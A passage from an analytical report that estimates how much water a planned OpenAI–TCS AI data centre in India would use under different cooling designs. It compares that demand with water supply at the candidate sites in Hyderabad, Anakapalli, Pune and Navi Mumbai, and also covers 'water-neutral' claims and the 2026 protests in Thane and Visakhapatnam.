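The benefit of a cooling tower varies considerably between the candidate sites. On a May afternoon in Hyderabad, the air might be at 41 °C with a wet-bulb temperature of 24 °C, so a tower could produce far cooler water than a dry cooler could. On a monsoon day near Visakhapatnam, the air might be at 32 °C with a wet-bulb temperature of 28 °C. A tower has a much smaller advantage there, and the lower maximum air temperature makes dry cooling easier. A tower helps most in Hyderabad just before the monsoon, when reservoirs tend to be low.

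EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, estimates that a 150 MW data centre would use 970 million gallons of water a year (24.5 million litres per MW) with water-cooled chillers, but 69 million gallons (1.7 million litres per MW) with liquid cooling and dry coolers. Microsoft's newer design circulates water between servers and chillers without evaporating any, and should save more than 125 million litres a year at each data centre, according to ITPro's *Data center water consumption is skyrocketing*.

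Hybrid designs can also use little water over a year. Peak Plus' *Contextualizing Data Center Water Use*, a company blog post, describes a scenario in which a 40 MW site in Phoenix, Arizona, uses water only to pre-cool the air entering its chillers. The site would need roughly 6 million litres a year, about 1% as much as an average golf course in the state. This estimate is not based on meter readings, and it would not apply exactly to Hyderabad, which has cooler summers and much warmer winters than Phoenix.

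A hybrid cooling system can use little water over a year but still need a lot on hot days. Suppose the first phase used dry cooling for most of the year and evaporated water to remove all its heat only in the hottest 7% of hours. At the rate worked out below, it would use about 130 million litres a year, an average of 0.35 million a day. On a day with ten such hours and the computers at full load, it would need 2.6 million litres, more than seven times the average.

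American water utilities already face high peak demand from data centres. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, report that data centres' peak-day demand is 6 to more than 30 times their average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for other users. According to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a large site with evaporative cooling often uses more than a million gallons (3.8 million litres) a day at its summer peak, and some planned sites would use up to 8 million gallons. If the first phase of the OpenAI–TCS capacity removed all its heat by evaporating water, it would need about 6.2 million litres on a day at full load. The pipes and treatment works would have to be big enough to supply that amount, even if the site used much less in cooler months.

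### Why warmer coolant helps

A dry cooler releases heat into the surrounding air, so its water must be hotter than that air. The hotter the liquid the chips can accept, the more hours of the year a site can run without chillers or evaporation.

The table assumes that the liquid entering the racks has to be 10 °C warmer than the outside air, with 6 °C at the dry cooler and 4 °C at the indoor heat exchanger. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes Hyderabad's hourly temperatures have an average of 27 °C and a standard deviation of 5.5 °C. A designer would use hourly weather records instead.

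| Liquid entering the racks | Hottest air in which a dry cooler is enough | Share of the year in Hyderabad |
|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 20 °C | about 10% |
| 40 °C | 30 °C | about 70% |
| 45 °C | 35 °C | about 93% |

The newest equipment is near the bottom of the table. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that water at 45 °C could cool the company's Vera Rubin systems and that data centres would not need water chillers. That is a bit optimistic for Hyderabad, where a dry cooler would not cool the water enough for around 600 hours a year, nearly all of them on afternoons from March to June. A small chiller or a water spray could cover those hours.

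Running the liquid that warm has drawbacks. Hotter chips leak more current, so they use slightly more power, and operators have less time to react if a pump fails. A cautious tenant might ask for 35 °C even if the hardware tolerates 45 °C. OpenAI will presumably have a say in the coolant temperature, so its preference could determine whether dry cooling is practical at a site that HyperVault designs.

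### Where the 25.5 million litres comes from

The best-known estimate of water use by Indian data centres is up to 25.5 million litres a year per megawatt. At that rate, the first 100 MW would use 2.55 billion litres a year (about 7 million a day), and the full gigawatt would use 25.5 billion litres a year (about 70 million a day).

Jagmeet Singh (2025) brought the figure of 25.5 million litres into the discussion of HyperVault in a TechCrunch article, *India's TCS gets TPG to fund half of $2B AI data center*. Singh noted that liquid cooling and dense racks raise questions about water, and credited the figure to S&P Global and, through it, the Uptime Institute. TechCrunch wrote "up to" 25.5 million litres, whereas Kang and Chauhan, the S&P Global analysts, had written "about". They did not state what kind of cooling the figure assumed.

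The estimate dates back to at least 2016. Mytton, in *How much water do data centers use?*, quotes an article from that year by Kevin Heslin of the Uptime Institute, and gives the figure as 25.55 million litres for a 1 MW data centre "using traditional cooling". That is 6.75 million US gallons, so the figure was probably first given in gallons. The passages Mytton quotes describe chillers that send their heat to cooling towers, so the estimate applies to roughly the most water-intensive system in common use and does not cover liquid cooling at the chip.

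451 Research (2020), a technology research firm, reached almost the same answer with a method that is easier to follow. It began with a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate of 15,768 cubic metres a year per MW of total load, which is 1.8 litres for every kilowatt-hour the site uses if it runs at full load all year. It then multiplied by a PUE of 1.6 to get about 25,000 cubic metres, or 25 million litres, a year per MW of IT load. The assumptions of full load and a PUE of 1.6 don't fit the reference case, in which the computers run at 80% and the PUE is 1.3.

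The Uptime Institute has since revised the view behind the older number. In a March 2025 research note, it wrote that legacy sites often consume large quantities of water through open cooling towers, but new data centres can use "little to no water for cooling" (Uptime Institute, 2025).

Other writers use these estimates loosely. Sen gives 25.5 million litres for a 1 MW site and, in the same sentence, 730 million for a 100 MW one. That is 7.3 million litres per MW at the larger site, less than a third of the smaller one's rate. The two numbers probably come from sources that assumed different cooling systems. Economies of scale can't explain the difference, because a kilowatt-hour of heat evaporates as much water in a big tower as in a small one.

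### Checking the estimate by physics

Evaporating a litre of water at the temperature of a cooling tower absorbs about 2.4 megajoules. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so removing one kilowatt-hour of heat evaporates about 1.5 litres.

The tower needs more water than it evaporates. Minerals stay behind and build up, so operators drain some of the water and replace it. The ratio of the water they supply to the water they drain is called the cycles of concentration. The supply needed is:

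Water supplied = water evaporated × cycles ÷ (cycles − 1)

At four cycles of concentration, a tower that evaporates 1.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of heat needs 2.0 litres in total. It would need 3.0 litres at two cycles and 1.8 at six. The US Department of Energy says two to four cycles are common and six or more are possible. Operators have to drain the tower more often if the groundwater is hard, so the quality of a local source affects how much water a site needs.

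In the reference case, the first phase turns 911 million kWh a year into heat. At 2.0 litres per kWh, cooling takes 1.82 billion litres of water a year, or 5 million a day. The full gigawatt would take ten times as much. About three quarters of this water evaporates, which is within the 70 to 90% range that Akinade and colleagues give for data centres, and the rest is drained. The estimate of water use is a little high, because cooling towers also lose some heat by warming the air.

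The published estimate is 40% above this calculation, mostly because it assumes full load. At 80% utilisation, it would fall from 2.55 to 2.04 billion litres, within 12% of the calculation. A less efficient building would account for the rest. The published figure of 25.5 million litres per MW is therefore reasonable for an older site running at full load with cooling towers, but too high for HyperVault even if all its cooling is evaporative.

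Trane Technologies (2026), which sells cooling equipment, writes that a 1 GW data centre with open cooling towers may consume more than 9,500 gallons of water a minute, or about 19 billion litres a year. This is close to the 17.5 billion litres calculated from the physics for 1 GW of heat released all year.

### What data centres report using

These figures can be compared using water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water used per kilowatt-hour of electricity the computers consume. In the reference case the computers use 701 million kWh a year, so removing all the site's heat by evaporation would give a WUE of 2.6 litres per kilowatt-hour.

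Real sites usually do better. *Strategic design for water-conscious data centres* (2025), by the engineering consultancy Arup, gives today's average as 1.8. It also cites a target of 0.4 in water-stressed places by 2040, set by the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, a European industry pledge. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory achieved 0.7, with a PUE of only 1.06, in a data centre that combines liquid cooling, a tower and an air-cooled system. The laboratory is in Colorado, where the air is much cooler and drier than in coastal Andhra Pradesh.

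Measurements from purely dry-cooled sites would make the best comparison, but operators tend to publish averages over all their sites, which mix wet and dry cooling. Koomey's *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* compared the top twenty operators in 2026 and found that seven published no WUE. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which funded the review, had the lowest WUE, followed by Meta. AWS reported 0.15 for 2024. EPRI's estimate for dry coolers works out at 0.2 if the computers always run at full load. That figure is modelled, but the AWS average suggests that it is achievable, at least in some climates.

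The table applies each WUE to the first phase. The "mixed" row assumes that HyperVault uses dry coolers for the liquid-cooled 70% of its heat and towers for the other 30%.

| Basis | WUE, litres per kWh | First phase, litres a year | First phase, litres a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heat evaporated | 2.6 | 1.82 billion | 5.0 million |
| Average site, from Arup | 1.8 | 1.26 billion | 3.5 million |
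| Mixed: 70% dry, 30% evaporated | 0.8 | 0.55 billion | 1.5 million |
| Hybrid site in Colorado | 0.7 | 0.49 billion | 1.3 million |
| European target for 2040 | 0.4 | 0.28 billion | 0.8 million |
| Dry coolers, from EPRI | 0.2 | 0.14 billion | 0.4 million |

The range for water use is thirteenfold, far wider than the uncertainty about electricity use. Even a dry-cooled site uses some water. CyrusOne's *Chilling Out* (2025), an operator's guide, lists humidifiers, fire suppression and staff facilities among the uses unrelated to cooling.

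Indian figures loosely support the lower half of the range. Down To Earth's *India's digital thirst* reports that STT GDC India, which runs 30 data centres, withdrew 1.15 billion litres in 2024. At 25.5 million litres per MW, that would be enough for only 45 MW. STT is one of the country's largest operators and almost certainly runs several times that capacity, so its sites must use much less water per MW than this estimate. Some of its halls may have been partly empty, which would also lower its water use per MW.

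A widely used estimate of the water used by India's data centres is implausibly high. CEEW, a Delhi think tank, cites a market research estimate that they used about 150 billion litres in 2024. They use roughly 8.5 TWh of electricity a year, so this works out to almost 18 litres per kilowatt-hour. Removing all their heat by evaporating water would take about 2 litres per kilowatt-hour. Including the water used at power stations would not explain the difference.

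WUE figures should be compared with care because companies calculate them differently. Koomey points out that some count all the water they withdraw and others only what they consume. At four cycles of concentration, counting only consumption lowers the figure by a quarter, even though the site uses the same amount of water. Companies also rarely make clear how they account for recycled wastewater. If HyperVault publishes a WUE, readers will need to know which method it used and whether the figure is for the site in question or an average of several.

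### Water used at power stations

Like data centres, coal plants need water to get rid of waste heat, and most use cooling towers. WUE does not count the water coal plants use.

In 2015, India's environment ministry limited how much water coal plants may use. Plants with cooling towers may use up to 3.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 3.0 if they started up after the beginning of 2017. The ministry originally set the limit for these newer plants at 2.5 and raised it to 3.0 in 2018. Plants cooled with seawater are exempt and use far less fresh water.

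Coal supplies about 70% of generation, so an average kilowatt-hour from the grid would need about 2.45 litres of water if coal plants used the legal limit for older plants. This estimate excludes nuclear plants and evaporation from reservoirs behind dams. It also treats the legal maximum as typical, though actual plants may use more or less. The table applies this rate to the supply mixes calculated earlier for the first phase.

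| Electricity supply | From the grid | Water at power stations, litres a year |
|---|---|---|
| All from the grid | 911 GWh | 2.23 billion |
| Annual matching, solar only | 492 GWh | 1.21 billion |
| Annual matching, half wind | 246 GWh | 0.60 billion |
| Hourly matching at 90% | 91 GWh | 0.22 billion |

With ordinary grid power, the power stations would use more water than the site, even if the site removed all its heat by evaporating water. A site cooled this way would use more than the power stations only if the grid supplied less than about 82% of its electricity. For a dry-cooled site, which uses very little water, the threshold is about 6%.

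The gap between water used for electricity and water used for cooling looks much wider in American figures. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Center for Water Policy talks about the extreme amounts of water used* puts US data centres' water use at 211 billion gallons through electricity and 17 billion for cooling, a ratio of about twelve to one. This ratio should not be applied to India. Mytton cites an older US estimate, based on 2003 data, of 7.6 litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity, more than twice the Indian limit for a coal plant. Estimates that high generally count evaporation from reservoirs. Many American data centres also evaporate little or no water on site, which raises the ratio.

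Buying solar and wind power reduces water use as well as carbon emissions, because neither source needs water for cooling. Buying certificates from existing renewable plants would not save water, because it would not displace any coal power.

### Whether dry cooling only moves the problem

Companies that sell water-based cooling argue that dry cooling saves water on site but uses more at the power station. SPX Cooling, which makes cooling towers, writes that a fossil plant may use more water to generate the electricity than a data centre's tower uses. *Smart Water Conservation for Future-Ready Data Centers* (2025), from the water treatment company Ecolab, similarly says that water-cooled data centres can use at least 20% less energy than air-cooled ones, and that a gas plant needs 570 to 1,100 litres of water per MWh. Indian coal plants may use three to six times that, so the argument should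 be stronger in India.

Dry cooling at HyperVault would save more water on site than power stations would use to supply the extra electricity it needs. Only that extra electricity counts against the saving, because the computers need power whichever cooling system the site has. In the reference case, replacing towers with dry coolers would save about 1.68 billion litres a year on site. If all the extra electricity came from older coal plants, dry cooling would have to use an extra 480 GWh a year to cancel that saving. This would increase the site's electricity use by more than half and raise its PUE from 1.3 to almost 2.0.

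Dry cooling would be much better than that. Even at a PUE of 1.6, the top of the range Nanda gave for air-cooled sites in India, generating the extra 210 GWh at coal plants would use at most 0.74 billion litres of water, leaving a net saving of more than 0.9 billion litres. With warm-liquid cooling at the chips, the penalty should be much smaller.

If dry cooling raised the site's electricity use by 10%, HyperVault would need another 91 GWh a year. That electricity would cost about Rs 68 crore at Rs 7.5 per kWh, and generating it would emit 65,000 tonnes of CO2 at the grid's average emissions rate. HyperVault would pay about Rs 400 for every thousand litres of water it saved. Industrial water in India generally costs much less than that, so a company considering only its bills would choose cooling towers.

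Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers use the most power when the air is hottest, and the grid connection has to cover that peak. If HyperVault had a 130 MW connection and the PUE rose to 1.5 on a May afternoon, only 87 MW would be left for computers. Akinade and colleagues describe this as part of a loop in which scarce water pushes sites towards less efficient cooling, which leaves less power for computing. India's solar farms also produce a lot on hot afternoons, so the extra cooling load would be fairly easy to supply with clean power, unlike the load at midnight.

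A litre of water used at the site is not equivalent to a litre used at a power station. A cooling tower in Hyderabad competes with the city's other users for water, while the extra coal power needed for air cooling might use water from a river hundreds of kilometres away. Depending on the two places, it could be reasonable to use two litres at the power station to save one at the site, or the reverse. Higgins (2026), in *The Sustainability Stack*, writes that the data centre company Equinix leans towards air cooling where water is short and evaporative cooling where the grid is short of power. Hyderabad may be short of both water and power in May.

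HyperVault could meet its PUE target with either a good dry-cooled site using warm liquid or an ordinary site with cooling towers, so we can't tell from the target which it has chosen. Koomey notes that using water on site often lowers the PUE, and that landlords with several tenants find it harder to keep both PUE and water use low because they don't control the computers. HyperVault is that sort of landlord, although having one very large tenant for the first phase should make it easier to agree on a coolant temperature.

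The size of the water connection would be better evidence of the cooling design. A request for 5 to 6 million litres a day for the first 100 MW would suggest cooling towers for the whole load, while one below half a million would suggest dry cooling. A request for about 2 or 3 million would suggest a hybrid system, or towers for the air-cooled part only. If HyperVault announced a "waterless" design but requested 5 million litres a day, it would need to explain the intended use of the water.

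## Finding the water at the candidate sites

OpenAI's first 100 MW would need between 0.4 and 5 million litres of water a day (MLD), depending on the cooling system, and the full gigawatt between 4 and 50 MLD. With the computers at full load and cooling towers removing all the heat, the upper figures rise to 6.2 and 62 MLD. Indian water utilities also report supply in MLD, so these estimates are fairly easy to compare with each candidate city's supply.

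### National totals

The national figures for data centre water use are unreliable. Syed and colleagues repeat an implausible total of 150 billion litres for 2024, which they attribute to 271 data centres and say should double by 2030. Even if every site evaporated water at the highest rate the paper gives for hot climates, the total would be only about 17 billion litres, slightly less than OpenAI's gigawatt of capacity would use with cooling towers.

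Even a correct total would reveal little about any one site. Farming uses far more water than data centres ever will, but as The India Forum points out, water availability varies by region and season. Syed and colleagues cite a World Resources Institute index that gives India 3.05 out of 5 for water stress, with 43.4% of its sub-regions in the worst category. In Krishnan (2026), *India woos global tech, bets big on AI data centers*, Divij Joshi of the think tank ODI Global calls the water and power demands of data centres a huge challenge for Indian cities already short of water.

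### Hyderabad

Hyderabad gets its drinking water from the Krishna and Godavari rivers and from two nearer sources, Singur and Manjeera. Hyderabad News Hunt quotes state minister Ponnam Prabhakar as putting the current supply at 650 million gallons a day. Indian utilities use the imperial gallon, so this is about 2,950 million litres a day (MLD).

The water board expects demand to reach 835 MGD (3,800 MLD) by 2027 and 1,114 MGD (5,060 MLD) by 2047, according to IndToday's *Water Board Plans Daily Drinking Water For Every Home*. Murthy (2025), in *Every household in Hyderabad to get daily drinking water supply by 2027*, gives the same numbers in MLD. The unit must be a mistake, because 835 MLD is less than a third of what the city already receives.

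Without new supply, Hyderabad would be about 840 MLD short in 2027. The state is building a pipeline scheme to bring another 20 TMC a year from the Godavari (one TMC is a thousand million cubic feet, or 28.3 billion litres). The News Minute's *Foundation laid for project to bring more Godavari water to Hyderabad* reports that 16 TMC of this is for drinking. That is 1,240 MLD, enough to close the gap if the scheme is finished on time. Murthy reports that at the end of 2025 many areas still had water only on alternate days, and the outskirts once every three or four days.

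On 20 July 2026, the Singur reservoir held 4.29 TMC of its 29.91 TMC capacity, according to Telangana Today's *Singur will not be able to supply drinking water after 45 days* (2026), and engineers cannot draw drinking water from it below 3 TMC. In September, the head of the water board asked for a plan to divert 40 MGD (180 MLD) from another state scheme if rain stayed scarce, according to Telangana Today's *HMWSSB plans alternatives if scanty rainfall hits Singur water supplies* (2026). That diversion is more than three times what a gigawatt of data centre capacity with cooling towers would use on an average day.

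Hyderabad has much more treated sewage available. Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Plans To Supply Grey Water To Data Centres* puts the amount at 1,100 MLD. The chief minister has suggested a ring main linking the treatment plants to two holding tanks, from which pumps would supply the data centres. An unnamed official said new pipelines would have to reach Bharat Future City, where HyperVault has its land, and that industry would pay half the cost. The official also said the law bars data centres from using fresh water, which would make treated sewage the obvious source.

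A gigawatt of data centres with cooling towers would use under 5% of that 1,100 MLD of treated sewage, but HyperVault would have competitors for it. w.media's *Telangana reveals plans to build a 1,500-acre data center city* counts 11 GW of planned data centres in the state, based on signed memorandums. If all were built with cooling towers, they would need 550 MLD, half the treated sewage. Murthy reports that new plants should raise treatment capacity to 2,850 MLD, so that demand would still be manageable.

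The state may not have worked out the demand very carefully. Deccan Chronicle gives a rate of 15 million litres a year per megawatt and a total of 2.1 billion litres for the existing and upcoming data centres around Hyderabad. At that rate, 2.1 billion litres would serve only 140 MW, but the same article says 800 MW is under way.

### Anakapalli

The reported Anakapalli site would probably rely on the Godavari too. In August 2026 Nara Lokesh, the IT minister of Andhra Pradesh, told the state assembly that data centres around Visakhapatnam would get water through dedicated pipelines from the industrial share of the Polavaram project, a large dam on the river. Telangana Today's *Andhra govt allays fears over data centres affecting water supply to Vizag* (2026) reports his estimate that 6.5 GW of data centres would need about 3 TMC a year.

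Three TMC a year is 233 MLD, or 36 MLD per gigawatt. This is within the range estimated for the OpenAI capacity and close to an average site's use, so the state appears to be planning for a good deal of evaporative cooling. A speaker at a public meeting in Visakhapatnam gave a similar figure, 40 MLD for a gigawatt of water-cooled capacity, according to NYOOOZ's *Visakhapatnam data-centre debate puts water and power readiness in focus* (2026).

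Lokesh also said that a 1 GW thermal power plant uses nearly ten times as much water as a data centre, which doesn't fit his figure of 3 TMC. That figure implies 13 billion litres a year for a gigawatt data centre. A gigawatt of coal capacity running at India's average load would use about 20 billion litres a year at the legal limit for older plants, or about 1.5 times as much. His comparison holds only for data centres that use dry cooling.

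HyperVault may not be covered by the plan. Lokesh said the state had capped data centres at 6.5 GW and had already allocated the whole amount, but he did not say whether HyperVault was included. The grid plan published in June listed 16 projects with 9.1 GW of IT load, so some of them must have received no allocation.

The water may also arrive after it is needed. Lokesh expected water from Polavaram to start reaching the city within 18 months, by February 2028, but a first phase at Anakapalli could be ready a month earlier. The India Forum says the state still has to pay for the canal to Visakhapatnam and for pumping the water from there to each data centre, and predicts that the public will bear the cost.

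Until then, everyone shares the existing supply, which in Visakhapatnam has been roughly 400 MLD in recent years. The city runs short of water every summer. Aruna (2026), in *Vizag IT Hub Faces Water Stress, Firms Urged to Conserve*, reports that use at two IT campuses there rose from about 4.5 MLD to nearly 6.2 MLD in three to four years. OpenAI's first phase would also need 6.2 MLD on a day at full load if it were cooled entirely by towers.

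Coastal sites could use seawater, an option that Hyderabad and Pune lack. CNA's *India’s Visakhapatnam looks to Singapore for ideas to tackle water shortages* (2026) describes interest in Singapore's approach of recycling sewage and desalinating seawater. NTPC's Simhadri power station, in Anakapalli district, already uses seawater in its cooling towers.

### Pune

The land HyperVault bought at Bopkhel is in Pimpri-Chinchwad, a city next to Pune with its own water utility, which draws mainly on the Pawana dam. Bhatkhande, in *Pimpri-Chinchwad*, puts supply at 650 MLD, demand at 770 MLD and network losses at 35%. His other reports put supply at 635 and 665 MLD, but all three figures leave the city more than 100 MLD short. Residents have had water only on alternate days for about seven years.

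The city cut supply by 15% from 20 June 2026 because the dam was critically low and the monsoon was late, Bhatkhande reported in *Pune*. The state asked households, farmers and businesses to use water only for drinking until the end of August, according to Bhatkhande's *PCMC Water Crisis*. After a poor monsoon, the city planned another 10% cut from 16 October.

Pune itself could not easily supply the water. Bhagat, in *Residents Fear Hardship As Pune Plans Alternate-Day Water Supply*, reports that the city's dams held about 3 TMC of usable water in June, against a demand of 1,500 MLD. That volume would meet demand for 57 days.

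The Bopkhel land could hold about 330 MW of data centre capacity, which would need 16 to 17 MLD of water with cooling towers. A 35% loss to leaks in Pimpri-Chinchwad is about 230 MLD, so repairing a small part of the network could free enough water for HyperVault. Treated sewage is the more practical source. The city produces around 340 MLD of sewage, based on the usual Indian planning assumption that 80% of the water reaching users returns as sewage.

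### Navi Mumbai

Storyboard18's *TCS eyes AWS, OpenAI tie-ups for 120 MW Navi Mumbai data centre* (January 2026) relayed a report that TCS was discussing a site in Navi Mumbai with both Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, and that the site would be HyperVault's first to open. HyperVault has not confirmed any land in the city.

Navi Mumbai, unusually, owns a dam, Morbe, which can supply about 450 MLD. A state agency supplies many of the industrial estates separately. The city also has two plants that together treat about 40 MLD of sewage to a standard that industry can use. A 120 MW data centre with cooling towers would need 6 MLD, or 15% of the plants' output.

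Neighbouring Mumbai has a separate supply and a worse shortage. Water Today's *Mumbai to Double Water Supply by 2030* puts its shortfall at 450 MLD, and The India Forum reports that its lakes fell below 7% of capacity in June 2026. Navi Mumbai depends on the same monsoon, so a dry year is likely to affect both.

### Where the demand would be large

The table compares the estimates with each city's average supply. The lower end of each range assumes dry coolers, and the upper end assumes that cooling towers remove all the heat. The supply figures for Visakhapatnam and Navi Mumbai are approximate.

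| Site | City supply | First 100 MW | Full gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad | 2,950 MLD | 0.01–0.2% | 0.1–1.7% |
| Anakapalli (compared with Visakhapatnam) | about 400 MLD | 0.1–1.3% | 1–13% |
| Pune (Pimpri-Chinchwad) | 650 MLD | 0.1–0.8% | 0.6–8% |
| Navi Mumbai | about 450 MLD | 0.1–1.1% | 0.9–11% |

The first phase would add only a small amount to water demand at any of the four candidate sites. A gigawatt of capacity with cooling towers would add a very large amount near Visakhapatnam or in Navi Mumbai, though nobody has proposed a gigawatt for Navi Mumbai. The Pune land is too small for a gigawatt. With dry cooling, even a gigawatt would take about 1% or less of the water supply at any of the four sites.

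These percentages slightly understate the data centre's effect, because existing users already take all the water. In Pimpri-Chinchwad, 5 MLD is under 1% of the supply, but it would add 4% to the shortfall. If HyperVault took drinking water there, other users would get less.

### Why the worst day matters most

A yearly total doesn't show whether enough water is available when it is needed. Reservoirs are filling in August but may be almost empty in early June. Cooling towers and hybrid systems need the most water on hot afternoons between March and June. A hybrid system could then use more than seven times its yearly average, so a utility that planned for the average would commit far too little water.

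A data centre also can't cope with a water cut as a household does, by filling buckets on alternate days. It can store water, but this takes a lot of land. A 30-day supply at 6.2 MLD is 186 million litres, which would fill a five-metre-deep pond covering about nine acres. For the full gigawatt, the pond would cover around 92 acres, more than a third of the Hyderabad campus.

HyperVault should therefore be able to say where it would get its peak-day water supply in a year like 2026. A plan that depended on a municipal drinking water connection would have failed in Pimpri-Chinchwad that June unless the city had prioritised the data centre over its residents.

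### Choosing a source

The costs and energy use below are rough, typical figures for India, per thousand litres. None is an offer to HyperVault.

| Source | Treatment for cooling | Cost | Energy | Reliability | Indian example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | Softening, chemicals to stop growth | Rs 50–150 | 0.5–2 kWh | Cities cut supply in droughts | Amazon, Thane (staff use only) |
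| Groundwater | Softening, sometimes reverse osmosis | Rs 10–40 | 0.3–1 kWh | Wells can fail in summer | Coca-Cola, Plachimada, until 2004 |
| Treated sewage | Fine filtration, disinfection, sometimes reverse osmosis | Rs 20–60 | 0.5–1.5 kWh | Steady, once a pipeline exists | Koradi power station, near Nagpur |
| Desalinated seawater | Reverse osmosis | Rs 50–100 | 3–4 kWh | Doesn't depend on rain | Reliance refinery, Jamnagar |

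**Drinking water** is the easiest source to connect to, but its use is the hardest to justify. Supplying it in Hyderabad also takes a lot of energy because pumps have to lift river water around 400 metres, which uses about 1.5 kWh per thousand litres.

**Groundwater** is cheap, but it is often hard, so a cooling tower uses more of it. Pumping it also brings a data centre into conflict with its nearest neighbours. Coca-Cola's bottling plant at Plachimada in Kerala closed in 2004 after villagers blamed it for their failing wells. Convergence Now's *Is India Prioritising Data Centres Over Water Security?* reports a similar complaint from a village beside the Yotta data centre park in Uttar Pradesh, where people say they now have to dig to 80 feet for water they once found at 20 to 30. Their account doesn't establish that the data centre caused the fall, since farms and new housing could also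 lower the water table.

Data centres can use recycled water for cooling, although the same article argues that its minerals make fresh water necessary. The minerals form scale on pipes, but operators can filter them out or drain the tower more often. The Koradi power station uses treated sewage from Nagpur for cooling, and it needs much more cooling than OpenAI's first phase. Sewage also keeps flowing in a drought. If Hyderabad cut its water supply by 15%, its sewage would fall by a similar percentage, leaving over 900 MLD.

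About three quarters of the water a cooling tower takes in evaporates, so it never returns to the river. Officials in Hyderabad see this as a benefit, since less treated sewage would enter the polluted Musi, but farmers downstream irrigate with that water and would have less of it.

**Desalinated seawater** would add little to a data centre's total energy use, despite its reputation for being energy-intensive. Supplying the first phase with 5 MLD at 3.5 kWh per thousand litres would take 6.4 GWh a year, or 0.7% of the site's electricity. Disposing of the leftover brine without harming fisheries is probably a harder problem than supplying the energy.

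Even at Rs 100 per thousand litres, water for a first phase cooled entirely by evaporation would cost Rs 18 crore a year, about a quarter of the likely cost of the extra electricity needed for dry cooling. Water scarcity and public opposition are more likely than price to lead HyperVault to do without cooling towers.

Microsoft (2025) says its Indian facilities will have air-cooled chillers and use no water for cooling. Amazon and Google have given similar assurances about data centres in India, but HyperVault has not.

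### What "water-neutral" could mean

In September 2026, TCS promised "water-neutral design principles" for the Hyderabad campus, but it did not define the term or give a volume, source or date. The promise covers only that campus, so it would not apply to OpenAI's first phase if HyperVault built it at Anakapalli. The February announcements of the OpenAI deal contained no similar promise. Stan (2026), in *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad*, points out that nobody in India has to prove such a claim, whereas European data centres must report their water use each year.

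The phrase could mean at least three things: that the site uses very little water, that it runs on reused water, or that the company puts back as much water as it takes, usually by restoring lakes or recharging groundwater elsewhere. A site can meet any one of these definitions without meeting the others, as three possible designs for the first 100 MW show.

| Design | Low use | Reuse | Replenishment |
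|---|---|---|---|
| Dry coolers, 0.4 MLD of drinking water | Yes | No | No |
| Towers, 5 MLD of treated sewage | No | Yes | No |
| Towers, 5 MLD of drinking water, and lake restoration credited with 1.8 billion litres a year | No | No | Yes |

HyperVault could call all three water-neutral. The third would be the worst for Hyderabad in a dry May, because it would use 5 MLD of the city's tap water while the restored lake might be in another district and fill only during the monsoon.

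Rainwater collected on the campus would not meet its demand, even with dry cooling. Hyderabad gets about 800 mm of rain a year, and the 264-acre site could collect perhaps 600 million litres of it. That is 3% of what a gigawatt of capacity would use with cooling towers, or a little over 40% of what it would use with dry cooling.

The word "design" leaves room too. HyperVault could follow water-neutral principles on paper and still miss them in operation, for example if the sewage pipeline were late and the site took tankers or drinking water in the meantime. To test the claim, outsiders would need:

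1. the water taken from each source, by month, with the highest day of the year
2. the amount discharged, where it goes and how clean it is
3. the IT energy over the same period, to calculate the water usage effectiveness
4. the volume, place and season of any replenishment, and who measured it
5. evidence that the replenishment would not have happened anyway
6. a statement of whether the claim includes water used at power stations.

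The last item could change the answer completely, because a site on ordinary grid power can use more water through the power stations that supply it than through its own cooling.

### The protests in Thane and Visakhapatnam

In the summer of 2026, residents of two Indian cities protested against large data centres. The Thane protest was about Amazon and the Visakhapatnam protest was about Google and its partner Adani; neither concerned an OpenAI–TCS project. On 10 August, Hindustan Times described them as among the first organised protests of their kind in the country.

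Amazon is planning a data centre on 53 to 58 acres in Balkum and Majiwada, in Thane, near Mumbai. Residents began campaigning against it when they learnt that data centres count as essential services, because they feared Amazon would get water and electricity first in a shortage. They also objected to heat, noise and the site's closeness to homes, schools and hospitals.

Amazon replied that it does not use water for cooling at any of its data centres in India, and that its permit for Thane was for 0.01 MLD, for toilets and drinking water. That is 10,000 litres a day, enough for about 220 office workers at the usual Indian allowance of 45 litres each. Evaporative cooling would need five times as much for a single megawatt, so Amazon could not run cooling towers on that permit unless it brought in water from elsewhere.

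The reply does less to address the residents' other complaints, because a dry-cooled site releases all its heat into the surrounding air and needs many fans to do so.

More than 100 people protested in Visakhapatnam on 19 July. They said the water would come from Polavaram or desalination, and that neither was suitable for a city already short of water. Citizens' groups also cited the year's El Niño-like weather, and two communist parties joined the opposition. By October, campaign posters warned that people "cannot drink data", according to *'Struggling with water scarcity': Google faces backlash over data centre in Vizag* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The Human Rights Forum, an Indian campaign group, complained that the city was taking on infrastructure costs and environmental risk without proper public debate, Deccan Chronicle reported.

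Google said it had commissioned independent environmental audits and had chosen "advanced air cooling to protect vital local water resources", but it gave no permit figure comparable to Amazon's. Its answer is also hard to reconcile with the state's estimate of 3 TMC for 6.5 GW. If Google's 2.5 GW used almost no water, that estimate would leave 58 MLD per gigawatt for the other 4 GW, more than they would need on average even if cooling towers removed all their heat. Either the state made its estimate before Google chose its cooling, or the estimate is a generous upper limit.

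Nobody has reported an organised protest against a HyperVault site, but objections have begun. In *Hyderabad to host 1-GW data centre; promises jobs but environmental concerns loom*, published the day after TCS announced the Hyderabad campus, Akula (2026) asked how a city without abundant water could supply it. Akula estimated that the campus would need 20 MLD, scaling up an International Energy Agency figure for a 100 MW site. An unnamed water conservationist told Akula that the city had run short of water even before summer began, and that companies building there should take up conservation projects. Donthi Narasimha Reddy, a policy expert, had petitioned the national government to require public hearings for data centres and other sites that give off heat continuously.

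At Anakapalli, HyperVault would enter an existing dispute, since the groups in Visakhapatnam oppose the whole data centre hub, including the Google site at Rambilli in the same district. Amazon's reply in Thane suggests that HyperVault would have to offer them a cooling design and a permit for too little water per day to run cooling towers.

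## Permits, charges and public reporting

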